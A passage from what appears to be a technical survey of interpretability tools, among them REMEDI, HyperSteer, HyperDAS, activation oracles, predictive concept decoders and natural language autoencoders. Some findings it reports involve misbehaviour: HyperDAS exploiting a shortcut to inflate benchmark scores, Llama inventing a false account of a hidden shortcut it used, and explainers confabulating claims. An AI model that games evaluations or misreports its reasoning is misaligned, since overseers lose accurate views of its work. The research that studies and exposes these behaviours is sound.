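Training adjusts the matrix W and the vector b so that the model continues with something like "the concert hall". For facts that contradict what the model would otherwise predict, an extra loss term makes the old answer less likely. Another term keeps the edit from changing predictions for the words between the name and the answer. The editor uses the same W and b for every attribute, so a user can describe a new attribute in words without collecting examples.

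Hernandez and colleagues tested REMEDI on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. One task was to pick a person's occupation from 28 options, given a sentence from their biography. GPT-J alone was right 55% of the time. When REMEDI turned the same sentence into a vector and added it to the person's name, accuracy rose to 71%. With no biography in the prompt, the vector raised accuracy from 5% to 66%. Some of this gain may come from REMEDI's training on 5,000 biographies with known occupations, which could teach W to recognise occupations that GPT-J would have missed.

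Another test used false facts, such as that the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. After REMEDI's edit, GPT-J gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% when the prompt simply stated the new fact. ROME succeeded every time but also changed about 21% of the model's predictions about similar entities. REMEDI cannot change these predictions, because it adds its vector only where the chosen entity appears. It can still change what else the model writes about that entity. After an edit saying that the mathematician Leonhard Euler worked in opera, GPT-J also wrote that he was born in Venice.

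The same vectors can be used to inspect the model without changing it. To find out where GPT-J places London Bridge, REMEDI computes one vector for "is located in London" and another for "is located in Arizona":

d = W h_attr + b

REMEDI then takes the dot product of each vector with the unedited activation at "London Bridge". Suppose the activation is (2, 1), the London vector is (1, 0) and the Arizona vector is (0, 1.5). The dot product is 2 for London and 1.5 for Arizona, so REMEDI predicts that the model will treat the bridge as being in London. If the prompt has just placed the bridge in Arizona, REMEDI is predicting that the model will ignore the prompt.

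Hernandez and colleagues checked how well such comparisons predict GPT-J's errors. The table gives the φ coefficient, the correlation between predicted and actual errors. A φ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Errors about known facts | Errors about facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| REMEDI | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Probe trained on true facts | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Probe trained on the model's own answers | 0.43 | 0.21 |
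| REMEDI on a randomly initialised model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Classifier trained on labelled errors | 0.93 | 0.93 |

REMEDI's vectors predict errors better than chance in both settings, even though it learned only to make edits, and only from prompts with no background text. The low scores on the random model indicate that the vectors reflect something GPT-J learned in training. But a correlation of about 0.25 is too low to rely on for any single fact. The researchers also report F1, a common measure of how well a classifier finds positive cases, but the random model scores higher on it than the trained one (0.54 against 0.39 for known facts), probably because an untrained model makes many more errors, which makes them easier to predict by guessing.

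REMEDI gives an explanation in the ordinary sense, such as "the model associates this bridge more with London than with Arizona". But it can only compare attributes that someone has thought to describe, and it doesn't show how the model arrived at the association. It has an advantage over an ordinary probe because its vectors were trained for their effect on the model's output, not just for their correlation with a fact.

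*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) describes a network that edits a model by taking an entity and generating a complete replacement for the model's internal representation of it. For Llama 2 7B, this network takes up 64 MB, regardless of how many facts it has to update.

### Editing from natural-language instructions

Requests to REMEDI are attributes of an entity. In *Flexible Model Interpretability through Natural Language Model Editing*, D'Oosterlinck, Demeester and colleagues (2023) wanted an editor that could follow any instruction, such as one to check a paragraph for spelling mistakes. They hoped one general editor could replace the separate data and experiments that researchers normally need for each concept.

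In one such system, GPT-2 takes the instruction and turns it into a single vector. The target model, LLaMA-2-7B, receives only the text that the instruction applies to. The system adds the vector to LLaMA's activation for the first token at one chosen layer. Training adjusts only GPT-2, with the goal of making LLaMA produce the right response. Because LLaMA stays unchanged and never receives the instruction itself, the vector is its only source of information about the instruction.

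D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared the editor with two versions of LLaMA that they fine-tuned, one with the instructions and one without. On new examples, they measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts the correct text. A lower score is better, and 1 is perfect.

| System | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LLaMA fine-tuned without instructions | 1.226 |
| Editor at layer 2 | 1.151 |
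| Editor at layer 10 | 1.148 |
| Editor at layer 20 | 1.148 |
| Editor at layer 30 | 1.153 |
| LLaMA fine-tuned with instructions | 1.026 |

The editor closed 36% to 39% of the gap. This is a reasonable result for a single vector, especially since both comparison models could adapt their weights to the task and the edited model couldn't.

The scores are almost the same at every layer, so they don't indicate where LLaMA normally represents an instruction. LLaMA-2-7B has only 32 layers, so a vector added at layer 30 has very little computation left in which to affect the tokens that follow. It probably contributes something fairly simple, such as the kind of answer required. An editor that passed on the full instruction at layer 10 should have scored noticeably higher.

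D'Oosterlinck and colleagues acknowledge that these unrestricted edits have no interpretability benefit yet. Their plan was to restrict the edits so that success would be informative. To test whether a few neurons hold a concept, for instance, they would add a penalty on the total size of the change:

penalty = |h′₁ − h₁| + |h′₂ − h₂| + |h′₃ − h₃| + …

An L1 penalty, the same kind that SAEs use, would push the editor to change as few numbers as possible. If the editor still worked well, the numbers it changed would be good candidates for where the model handles the edited concept. Poor performance might mean that the concept isn't held in just a few neurons. Researchers could also restrict edits to certain layers or to simple weight changes.

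The paper reports no tests of these restrictions. It also warns that the editor may fail on unfamiliar instructions. Users can see from the output whether an edit had the intended effect, but the paper acknowledges that explanations based on the edits would need a separate check for faithfulness. The later HyperDAS does restrict its edits to selected tokens and a small set of directions.

### HyperSteer: from a prompt to a steering vector

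*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained an editor that turns written instructions into steering vectors. In one example, the instruction is to use C/C++ syntax and the prompt is "Explain how to sort lists of numbers". The editor outputs one vector, and the system adds it to the target model's residual stream at layer 20 for every token. The editor is a copy of the target model without its later layers, and all of its weights can change during training.

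The researchers compared three versions. The simplest takes only the instruction as input, so it always produces the same vector for the same concept. The second also takes the text of the user's prompt. The third takes the instruction and attends to the target model's activations on the prompt. They trained all three on about 16,000 instructions taken from the labels of Gemma Scope's SAE features, and scored them from 0 to 2 with the steering test from *AxBench*.

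| Method | Gemma 2 2B, familiar concepts | Gemma 2 2B, new concepts | Gemma 2 9B, familiar concepts | Gemma 2 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, with activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, with prompt text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | not tested | 0.630 | not tested |
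| SAE | 0.151 | not tested | 0.191 | not tested |

The best version of HyperSteer matches prompting on concepts from its training set but is clearly worse on new ones. It still scores higher on new concepts than ReFT-r1, which needs to train a separate vector for every concept. Inaccurate SAE labels are not a problem for HyperSteer, because it uses only their wording.

Performance on new concepts kept improving with more training instructions, but each further gain of the same size required several times more data. Starting from the target model's weights also helped. In a smaller test with Gemma 2 2B, an editor that started as a copy scored 0.733 on familiar concepts and 0.623 on new ones, compared with 0.601 and 0.582 for one that started from random weights. This doesn't settle whether explainers benefit from resembling their target, as Belinda Li suggests, because a randomly initialised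 network also has to learn English from scratch. The fair comparison would be with a different pretrained model of similar size.

The only label on a HyperSteer vector is the instruction that produced it, and Sun and colleagues don't present the vectors as explanations. They looked for geometric structure among vectors for the same concept but found none in their initial experiments. Giving the editor the target's activations improves results greatly, which suggests that the most effective change for a concept depends on what the target is doing at the time, whereas an SAE feature always has the same direction. However, the editor is a capable language model that receives the instruction, and the best version also receives the target's activations on the user's prompt. The editor could therefore work out part of the response and pass it on in the vector, so studying the vector might reveal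 as much about the editor as about the target.

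## When does a successful edit show how the model works?

Suppose an editor replaces part of the activation at "nna" and the model's answer changes from "Austria" to "France". The editor may have replaced the model's representation of the country, or it may have added new information. A vector that amounts to "answer France" would have the same effect even if the model represented the country somewhere else.

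A successful edit is evidence that the concept was already present at the edited location only if the edit would probably have failed without it. An editor that can only rearrange what the model already contains would probably fail in that case, but a powerful editor is much less likely to. The natural-language editor that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained did about equally well at layers 2 and 30, so its success is hardly evidence for any particular location.

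### How HyperDAS locates a concept

Unlike most trained editors, HyperDAS outputs a claim about which tokens and directions in the model hold a concept. Researchers using distributed alignment search (DAS), the method HyperDAS extends, have to pick the place in the model themselves. HyperDAS picks the tokens, but researchers still choose the layer.

Sun and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the target model. HyperDAS processes a description, such as "the country of a city", with a transformer of eight blocks. Every block also attends to the target's activations, from all layers, on the base prompt ("Vienna is in") and the counterfactual prompt ("I love Paris"). The transformer produces a single vector, e, which encodes the concept and information about the two prompts.

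HyperDAS uses e to score every pairing of a base token with a counterfactual token, as well as the option of leaving each base token unchanged. During training, the scores are fractions, so one edit can blend several tokens. During testing, a pair is used only if it has the highest score for both of its tokens. In this example, the remaining pair is "nna" and "Paris".

The last step is to choose the directions. HyperDAS learns one set of 128 perpendicular directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream and adjusts this set for each case. A small network turns e into a vector v, and each direction r in the set becomes

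r′ = r − 2 × (r · v) / (v · v) × v

This is a Householder transformation, which reflects r across everything perpendicular to v. With v = (1, 1) and r = (1, 0), r · v is 1 and v · v is 2, so

r′ = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

A reflection preserves lengths and right angles, so the new directions are still perpendicular to each other. HyperDAS then performs an ordinary interchange intervention at "nna" along these 128 directions.

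The reflection in HyperDAS can replace only one of the 128 dimensions, because it leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Any two subspaces that the same HyperDAS model constructs therefore share at least 126 dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that the v vectors for each attribute form a cluster, and suggest that this is how HyperDAS separates attributes. If so, the separation depends on one or two directions, and perhaps also on the choice of tokens.

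### Scoring the edits with RAVEL

Sun and colleagues trained and tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, the benchmark from Huang and colleagues. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs, each with several attributes. The overall score is the average of the cause score, for changing the intended attribute, and the isolation score, for leaving the others unchanged:

disentangle score = (cause + isolation) / 2

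An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 100, because the tests use only facts that the model gets right, so its disentangle score is 50. In the original tests of Llama 2 7B on entities that were not in the training data, SAE features scored 48.6, slightly worse than doing nothing, and DAS scored 56.5. Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which also trains the directions to leave other attributes unchanged, scored highest at 60.1. Without this extra training, swapping a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time.

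Some of the failures are evidence about the model. The five supervised methods that failed to separate country from language also had trouble with latitude and longitude. Because the methods have different training objectives, their shared difficulty suggests that the attributes are entangled in Llama itself.

The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The "symmetric" versions of HyperDAS must treat the base and counterfactual prompts alike when selecting tokens.

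| Method | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities | Disentangle score, all entity types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 55.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one model per entity type | 70.8 | 93.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one model for all types | 58.8 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one model per type | 76.9 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one model for all types | 16.8 | 94.7 | 54.8 |

HyperDAS improves on MDAS by almost nine points but takes about 2.4 times as much compute to train on one attribute. It may do better partly because it can choose where to edit. MDAS always edits the last token of the entity's name, while HyperDAS selects more than one token 53% of the time.

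### High scores for the wrong reasons

Sun and colleagues worried that HyperDAS might do well on RAVEL without finding anything in the model, and they saw this happen. In one example, the base prompt asks which country Vienna is in, and the instruction is to locate the city's latitude. A correct edit would swap the latitude and leave "Austria" as the answer. HyperDAS could detect from the target's activations that the question was about a country, so it learned to make no edit whenever the question and the instruction didn't match. This gave it good isolation scores without separating latitude from country. To block the shortcut, the researchers hid all activations starting at the mention of the attribute.

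One ablation suggests how much HyperDAS still relies on the prompts. It removed the attention from HyperDAS's transformer to the target's activations, so that v depended only on the description. For cities, the cause score fell only from 70.8 to 68.2, but isolation fell from 93.9 to 83.9. HyperDAS therefore doesn't need a different direction for every prompt to change an attribute, which is evidence against the simplest kind of injection. But the old shortcut used to inflate isolation, so the larger drop in that score may mean that some of the shortcut survived the masking. It may also mean that HyperDAS just selects better tokens when it has more information.

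Another problem was that HyperDAS could blend tokens during training. To discourage this, Sun and colleagues penalised it for pairing one counterfactual token with several base tokens. They compared three versions trained on occupations, with no penalty, a moderate one and an excessive one. All three scored about 94 when blending was allowed, so the score alone could not be used to tell them apart. Only the version with the moderate penalty learned a sensible pattern. The version with no penalty copied the entity's last token into most of the base prompt. The version with the excessive penalty mixed all the activations together, and it failed completely when each token could have only one partner. The researchers regard such mixing as closer to steering than to interpretation.

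The best version of HyperDAS also reads and writes at different token positions. For cities whose names have three tokens, it nearly always reads the attribute from the last token of the counterfactual city but usually writes it to the second-to-last token of the base city. If HyperDAS had found where the model stores the country, one would expect it to read and write at that same position. The researchers therefore also trained the symmetric version, which mostly uses the last token for both.

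The symmetric version averages 76.9, barely above MDAS. Most of its disadvantage relative to the asymmetric version comes from verbs, and it does slightly better on cities. A single symmetric model for all entity types learned to do almost nothing, scoring 54.8 with cause scores between 2 and 22.

Asymmetry makes the choice of tokens weak evidence of where the concept is. It doesn't prove injection, since the model might keep copies of the country at several tokens. The choice of tokens is also weak evidence at layer 29, where HyperDAS often wrote to punctuation in prompts formatted as code. Those tokens may hold the attribute or just be good places to write it.

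### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested directly whether edits work best where a model stores a fact. They located facts with causal tracing. In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring perceptron layers and measure how much of the probability returns:

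tracing effect = p(Seattle, with noise and restored activations) − p(Seattle, with noise)

A large tracing effect at some layers suggests that those layers carry the fact. The researchers then edited each fact with ROME, an editing formula that changes one perceptron layer. If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work better at layers with a large tracing effect.

The tracing effect didn't predict how well ROME's edits worked. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the two was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

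This is partly because ROME is so effective. Its average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. They also tried fine-tuning and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer accounted for only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

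Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because all layers add to the same residual stream. In their view, finding where a model carries a fact and finding the best place to change it are different problems, and success at one may be no evidence about the other. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong about where the information is. Their view undermines a common way of validating interpretability results, in which researchers locate a concept, edit it there and treat the changed behaviour as confirmation. It also means that the layers a trained weight editor tends to change don't show where the model stores facts.

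### Directions that only seem to hold a concept

An interchange intervention might seem safer than a weight edit, because it only inserts values from a real input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that it can still mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output, y, through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

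y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The number h₁ also contains the input but has no effect on the output. The number h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

Now take x = 3 and swap in the values from x = 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. This swap adds 1 to both numbers and leaves h₃ alone:

(3, 0, 3) + (1, 1, 0) = (4, 1, 3)

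y = 2 × 1 + 3 = 5

The swap produces exactly the output that replacing the input would, yet h₃ is still 3. The direction works because h₁ detects the difference between the inputs and h₂ passes it on. h₂ is never 1 in normal operation, so the swap has put the network in a state that no input could produce, even though every inserted value came from a real input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, then swapped the model's activations along that direction between sentences to make it answer "John". The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A figure above 100% means the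 model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Perceptron layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part with no downstream effect | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the perceptron layer, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminates most of the effect, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. Swapping the layer's whole activation even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything the model computes at a token has to pass through it. HyperDAS also edits the residual stream, which is a point in its favour.

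They found the illusion with facts too. In GPT-2 XL, a swap along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the swap stopped working once they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They also showed that such swaps are closely related to the weight changes that ROME makes. ROME could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which could explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

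Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The first objection has some merit for the three-number network. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so the distinction depends on which coordinates one uses. In GPT-2, the equivalent rotation would have to mix a perceptron layer's activations with the residual stream, which matters if one thinks the boundaries between the model's components are real divisions in its computation. One could also say that the perceptron layer does represent the order of the names, but in two places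 that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because they expect nearly every perceptron layer between two communicating components to contain such a pair.

### Flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS and HyperDAS look for concepts only along straight directions. If a model encodes a concept in a more complicated way, a more flexible method might find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show the drawback of that flexibility in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They replace the rotation in DAS with an *alignment map*, which can be any reversible function. The map translates an activation into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The researcher can then swap one of those variables and translate the result back.

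With an unlimited map, any network that solves a task provably matches any algorithm for that task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every answer is reachable from some activation in each layer. Roughly, the activation then identifies the input, so an unlimited map can work out what the algorithm would do with that input and choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer. This works regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

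Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on a similar task with two names, where the algorithm's variable is whether the first or the second name comes up again. When they used a small reversible neural network as the flexible map, essentially 100% of swaps produced the predicted answer, even when the Pythia model had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps did well only once the model had learned the task.

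The researchers therefore see a dilemma, because linear methods may miss some concepts while unrestricted ones can find an algorithm that isn't there, and nobody has a principled way to choose a level of flexibility in between. The linear restriction looks reasonable for now. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do encode symbol sequences that way. However, most searches have used linear tools, which weakens this evidence.

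### Edits without consequences

An edit can also change a fact without changing what follows from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should also place it in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* by Cohen and colleagues (2023) examines these further changes, called ripple effects. Makelov and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that editing a single fact often fails to change logically related ones. In the PropMEND experiments, a model edited with MEND likewise repeated new facts but hardly ever used them.

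If an edit has no ripple effect, meaning that related answers stay the same, this suggests that it changed one answer and not the stored fact that the others depend on. But the model may also store the related facts separately. It might have learned "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France" as two unrelated facts, and then even a perfect edit to one would leave the other unchanged.

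Tests of ripple effects also conflict with tests of isolation. Suppose an edit moves Paris to Japan. A ripple-effect test expects the model to now place Paris in Asia, while RAVEL counts the edit as successful only if the model still places Paris in Europe. The correct result depends on how the model gets the continent. If it works out a city's continent from its country, changing the country in the right place should also change the continent. If it recalls both directly from the city's name, the continent should stay the same. An edit is therefore most informative when researchers use a specific mechanism to predict which other answers will change.

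### Checks that make an edit informative

Limiting an editor's capacity makes it harder for the editor to supply the answer itself. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose mechanism they knew. The task was to decide whether

(A and B) or (B and C)

is true, where A, B and C each state that two inputs are equal. One algorithm computes the two brackets and then combines them. Another computes B and "A or C", and requires both to be true. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. In both cases, linear maps at the relevant layer scored perfectly for the algorithm the network used, and only about 75% and 65% for the one it didn't. Flexible maps scored almost perfectly for both algorithms in both networks, so they could not identify the right one.

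Testing on new cases can expose an editor that has memorised its answers, but this depends on what is new in them. The flexible maps succeeded on random Pythia models when the test used new sentences. When the names were new as well, the maps no longer worked on a random model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. HyperDAS has passed only the easier kind of test, with new prompts about entities it had seen in training. All 928 Nobel laureates appear in both the training and the test data, and the training also covered every attribute in the test. A harder test would have it locate an attribute of cities when neither the attribute nor the cities had appeared in its training.

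Testing an edit on new cases doesn't rule out every error. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the illusory direction still worked. They exposed the illusion by removing the part of the edit that downstream components ignore and by swapping the whole activation.

Isolation scores are informative only alongside cause scores, and only if the editor can't tell which question the model is about to answer.

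Random controls show how much an editor can achieve without using anything the model learned in training. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the perceptron layer's weights in GPT-2 with random ones, they could still find a direction in the layer's activations that changed the model's answer, and this direction had a stronger effect than the one found with the trained weights. As with SAEs, a method that does as well on random weights as on trained ones isn't measuring what the model has learned.

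Sun and colleagues report no such control for HyperDAS, and a Llama with fully random weights wouldn't work as one because it would contain no information about countries. A better control would assign every city an arbitrary country and train HyperDAS to make Llama give that country after a swap. Llama has never learned these pairings, so an editor that only moves information around inside Llama should fail. If HyperDAS succeeded, its results with real countries would be much weaker evidence about Llama.

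## What can outside explainers that answer in sentences do?

With SAEs and trained editors, a person or another program still has to put the explanation into words. Newer explainers are language models that take another model's activations as input and write the explanation themselves. Two of these designs, predictive concept decoders and natural language autoencoders, reuse ideas from SAEs and trained editors.

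The simplest kind answers questions. *LatentQA* (2024) trained a language model on questions about activations from conversations in which the target model had received a known instruction. If the instruction was to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, for example, a question might ask how the assistant engages the user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) added yes-or-no questions and the task of predicting the tokens before or after the activation. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with an adapter. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes how the activation gets in. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the second layer the vector r at that token becomes

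r + ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

Here h is the target's activation, which the formula rescales to the length of the vector it is added to. The oracle then writes its answer like any other language model.

### An encoder that never receives the question

An explainer that reads the whole activation gives no indication of what its answer rests on. To make answers traceable, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, let only a few concepts through. Their encoder turns each activation a of Llama 3.1 8B into

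a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

This is nearly the formula for a TopK SAE, here with 32,768 concepts and 16 active at each token. A decoder, a copy of Llama with an adapter, receives the resulting vectors followed by a question. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to pick concepts that are useful for answering many different questions.

Unlike an SAE's reconstruction, a′ doesn't have to resemble a. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a strength of 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). An SAE has to turn that 5 back into something close to (3, 4), while W_emb can turn it into any vector that helps the decoder answer.

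Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama reads the first 32, the encoder compresses the activations of tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder has to predict the last 16 tokens, s₁ to s₁₆, one at a time:

loss = −log p(s₁ | concepts) − log p(s₂ | s₁, concepts) − …

This trains the encoder and decoder together and requires no labels. An extra term reactivates concepts that have stopped activating. Without it, nearly a third of the concepts stopped activating in a run of 72 million tokens. The loss depends on how the web page actually continued. Huang and colleagues tried matching Llama's predictions instead, but the results were slightly worse.

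In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's marital status. They kept only dialogues in which Llama's answers to several questions reflected the same assumption. They trained the decoder on 78 attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. After enough pretraining, it did about as well as a LatentQA model with access to the full activations. A decoder trained with a frozen SAE as its encoder did poorly.

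In one test case, a system message implied that the user was male, and the user asked about signs of hormonal imbalance. The decoder received only concepts from the question, which doesn't mention gender, but two of the active concepts were labelled as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person reading those labels might well miss the connection to gender, so the decoder's answer adds something to the list.

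SAEs still have an advantage when people want to read the concepts directly, with enough training data. When both were trained on the same text, the new encoder's labels predicted activations better than the labels of SAEs at fewer than 36 million tokens. With more data, SAEs with 50 active features overtook the encoder because its scores levelled off. SAEs trained to preserve Llama's output probabilities levelled off too, which suggests that the cause is training on predictions instead of activations.

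### What the decoder found

Huang and colleagues asked Llama for prime numbers around the 10,000th, which it hadn't memorised, and put each answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to describe a clever but made-up mathematical trick. The decoder's answers revealed the hint far more often than Llama's did. The decoder did best when the researchers removed the encoder at test time and passed it the full activations, but its answers then couldn't be traced to a few concepts. LatentQA did almost as well. The version with 16 concepts revealed the hint much less often, and only after 72 million tokens of training.

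Every prompt in this test contained a hint that Llama used, so the test can't distinguish an explainer that detects the use of a hint from one that only detects its presence in the prompt. One of LatentQA's answers was simply that the question had given the answer.

The test with injected concepts avoids this problem, because the concept doesn't appear in the text. For each of 58 concepts, the researchers subtracted Llama's activations on an unrelated paragraph from those on a paragraph about the concept. They added the difference to the activations for the message "Hi." and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than LatentQA did, or than Llama did when asked about itself. Its training had included no altered activations, so this is good evidence that it reads the activations. The researchers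 also checked which concept labels came closest to each injected vector. The encoder and an SAE both reliably gave at least one related label, but the SAE gave more relevant ones.

The decoder also detected when a jailbreak was about to make Llama comply with a harmful request, on average more often than LatentQA or direct questioning did.

Another case shows how the concepts can help to check an answer. When Llama refused harmful requests, it typically cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts and responsibility. Huang and colleagues call this independent evidence because the labels come from a separate process, but it's only partly independent, since the decoder's answer depends on the same concepts. The label also mentions full stops, so the concept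 may be active on plenty of ordinary text. It would be useful to compare how often it is active on harmless requests.

The other case is stronger because an intervention on Llama supports the explanation. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in more than 90% of them. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake.

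### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question, so its user doesn't need to know what to ask. An NLA works like an SAE that uses English text instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

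An NLA consists of two language models. The *verbalizer*, AV, receives one activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z of four or five short passages. The *reconstructor*, AR, reads only z and outputs a vector. Training tries to make that vector match the original activation:

loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the text only has to convey its direction. They train the reconstructor with ordinary regression and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, giving an explanation a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

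This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Both models start as copies of the target, and a copy writes nonsense when it first receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The warm start alone brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its original style. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

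For a demonstration, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. At the end of the line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit. A carrot would suggest a rabbit to most readers, so the explanation alone is weak evidence that Claude had planned the rhyme. The researchers therefore changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones, such as "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both texts through the reconstructor:

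Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, Claude no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

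Used this way, the reconstructor is an editor like HyperSteer, which turns text into a change to the activations. However, its training rewards it for matching activations and never measures how an edit affects the output. The rhyme result also has a familiar weakness, because the edited text contains the word "mouse" and the vector may just make that word more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a second experiment. They told Claude in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the resulting vector, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. They conclude that the explanation captured a belief Claude held before choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without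 Explaining*, suggest that the vector may instead act like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. This weaker reading seems safer, because an edit can supply information that the model did not have. The behaviour is also fragile, since it changed with small details of the prompt and didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

The researchers also trained verbalizers to work as activation oracles. These did better than oracles trained directly from Claude, but first training the model to reproduce the text before an activation often worked just as well and took less compute. The oracles' scores shifted by about 10% when the researchers reworded a question. One oracle, when asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think an oracle can base a false answer on the question, a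 cue that an NLA doesn't get.

### Why false claims survive training

NLAs also produce *confabulations*, which are specific false claims presented as if they had been read from the model. For example, one NLA explanation incorrectly described a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty as citing a particular historical record. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller Claude model to check the claims that could be compared with the text. About 64% of claims about a text's theme passed this check, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading NLAs for themes rather than individual claims.

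False details persist because they may barely raise the loss. If the reconstructor returns almost the same vector for "King Sejong" and "King Jungjong", for example, naming the wrong king barely changes the verbalizer's loss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, but the test was unreliable for any single claim.

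False wording can even be useful for reconstruction. Denamganaï proves this with an argument about relabelling. Let σ be any reversible rule for rewriting explanations, such as exchanging "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it before reading, then

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

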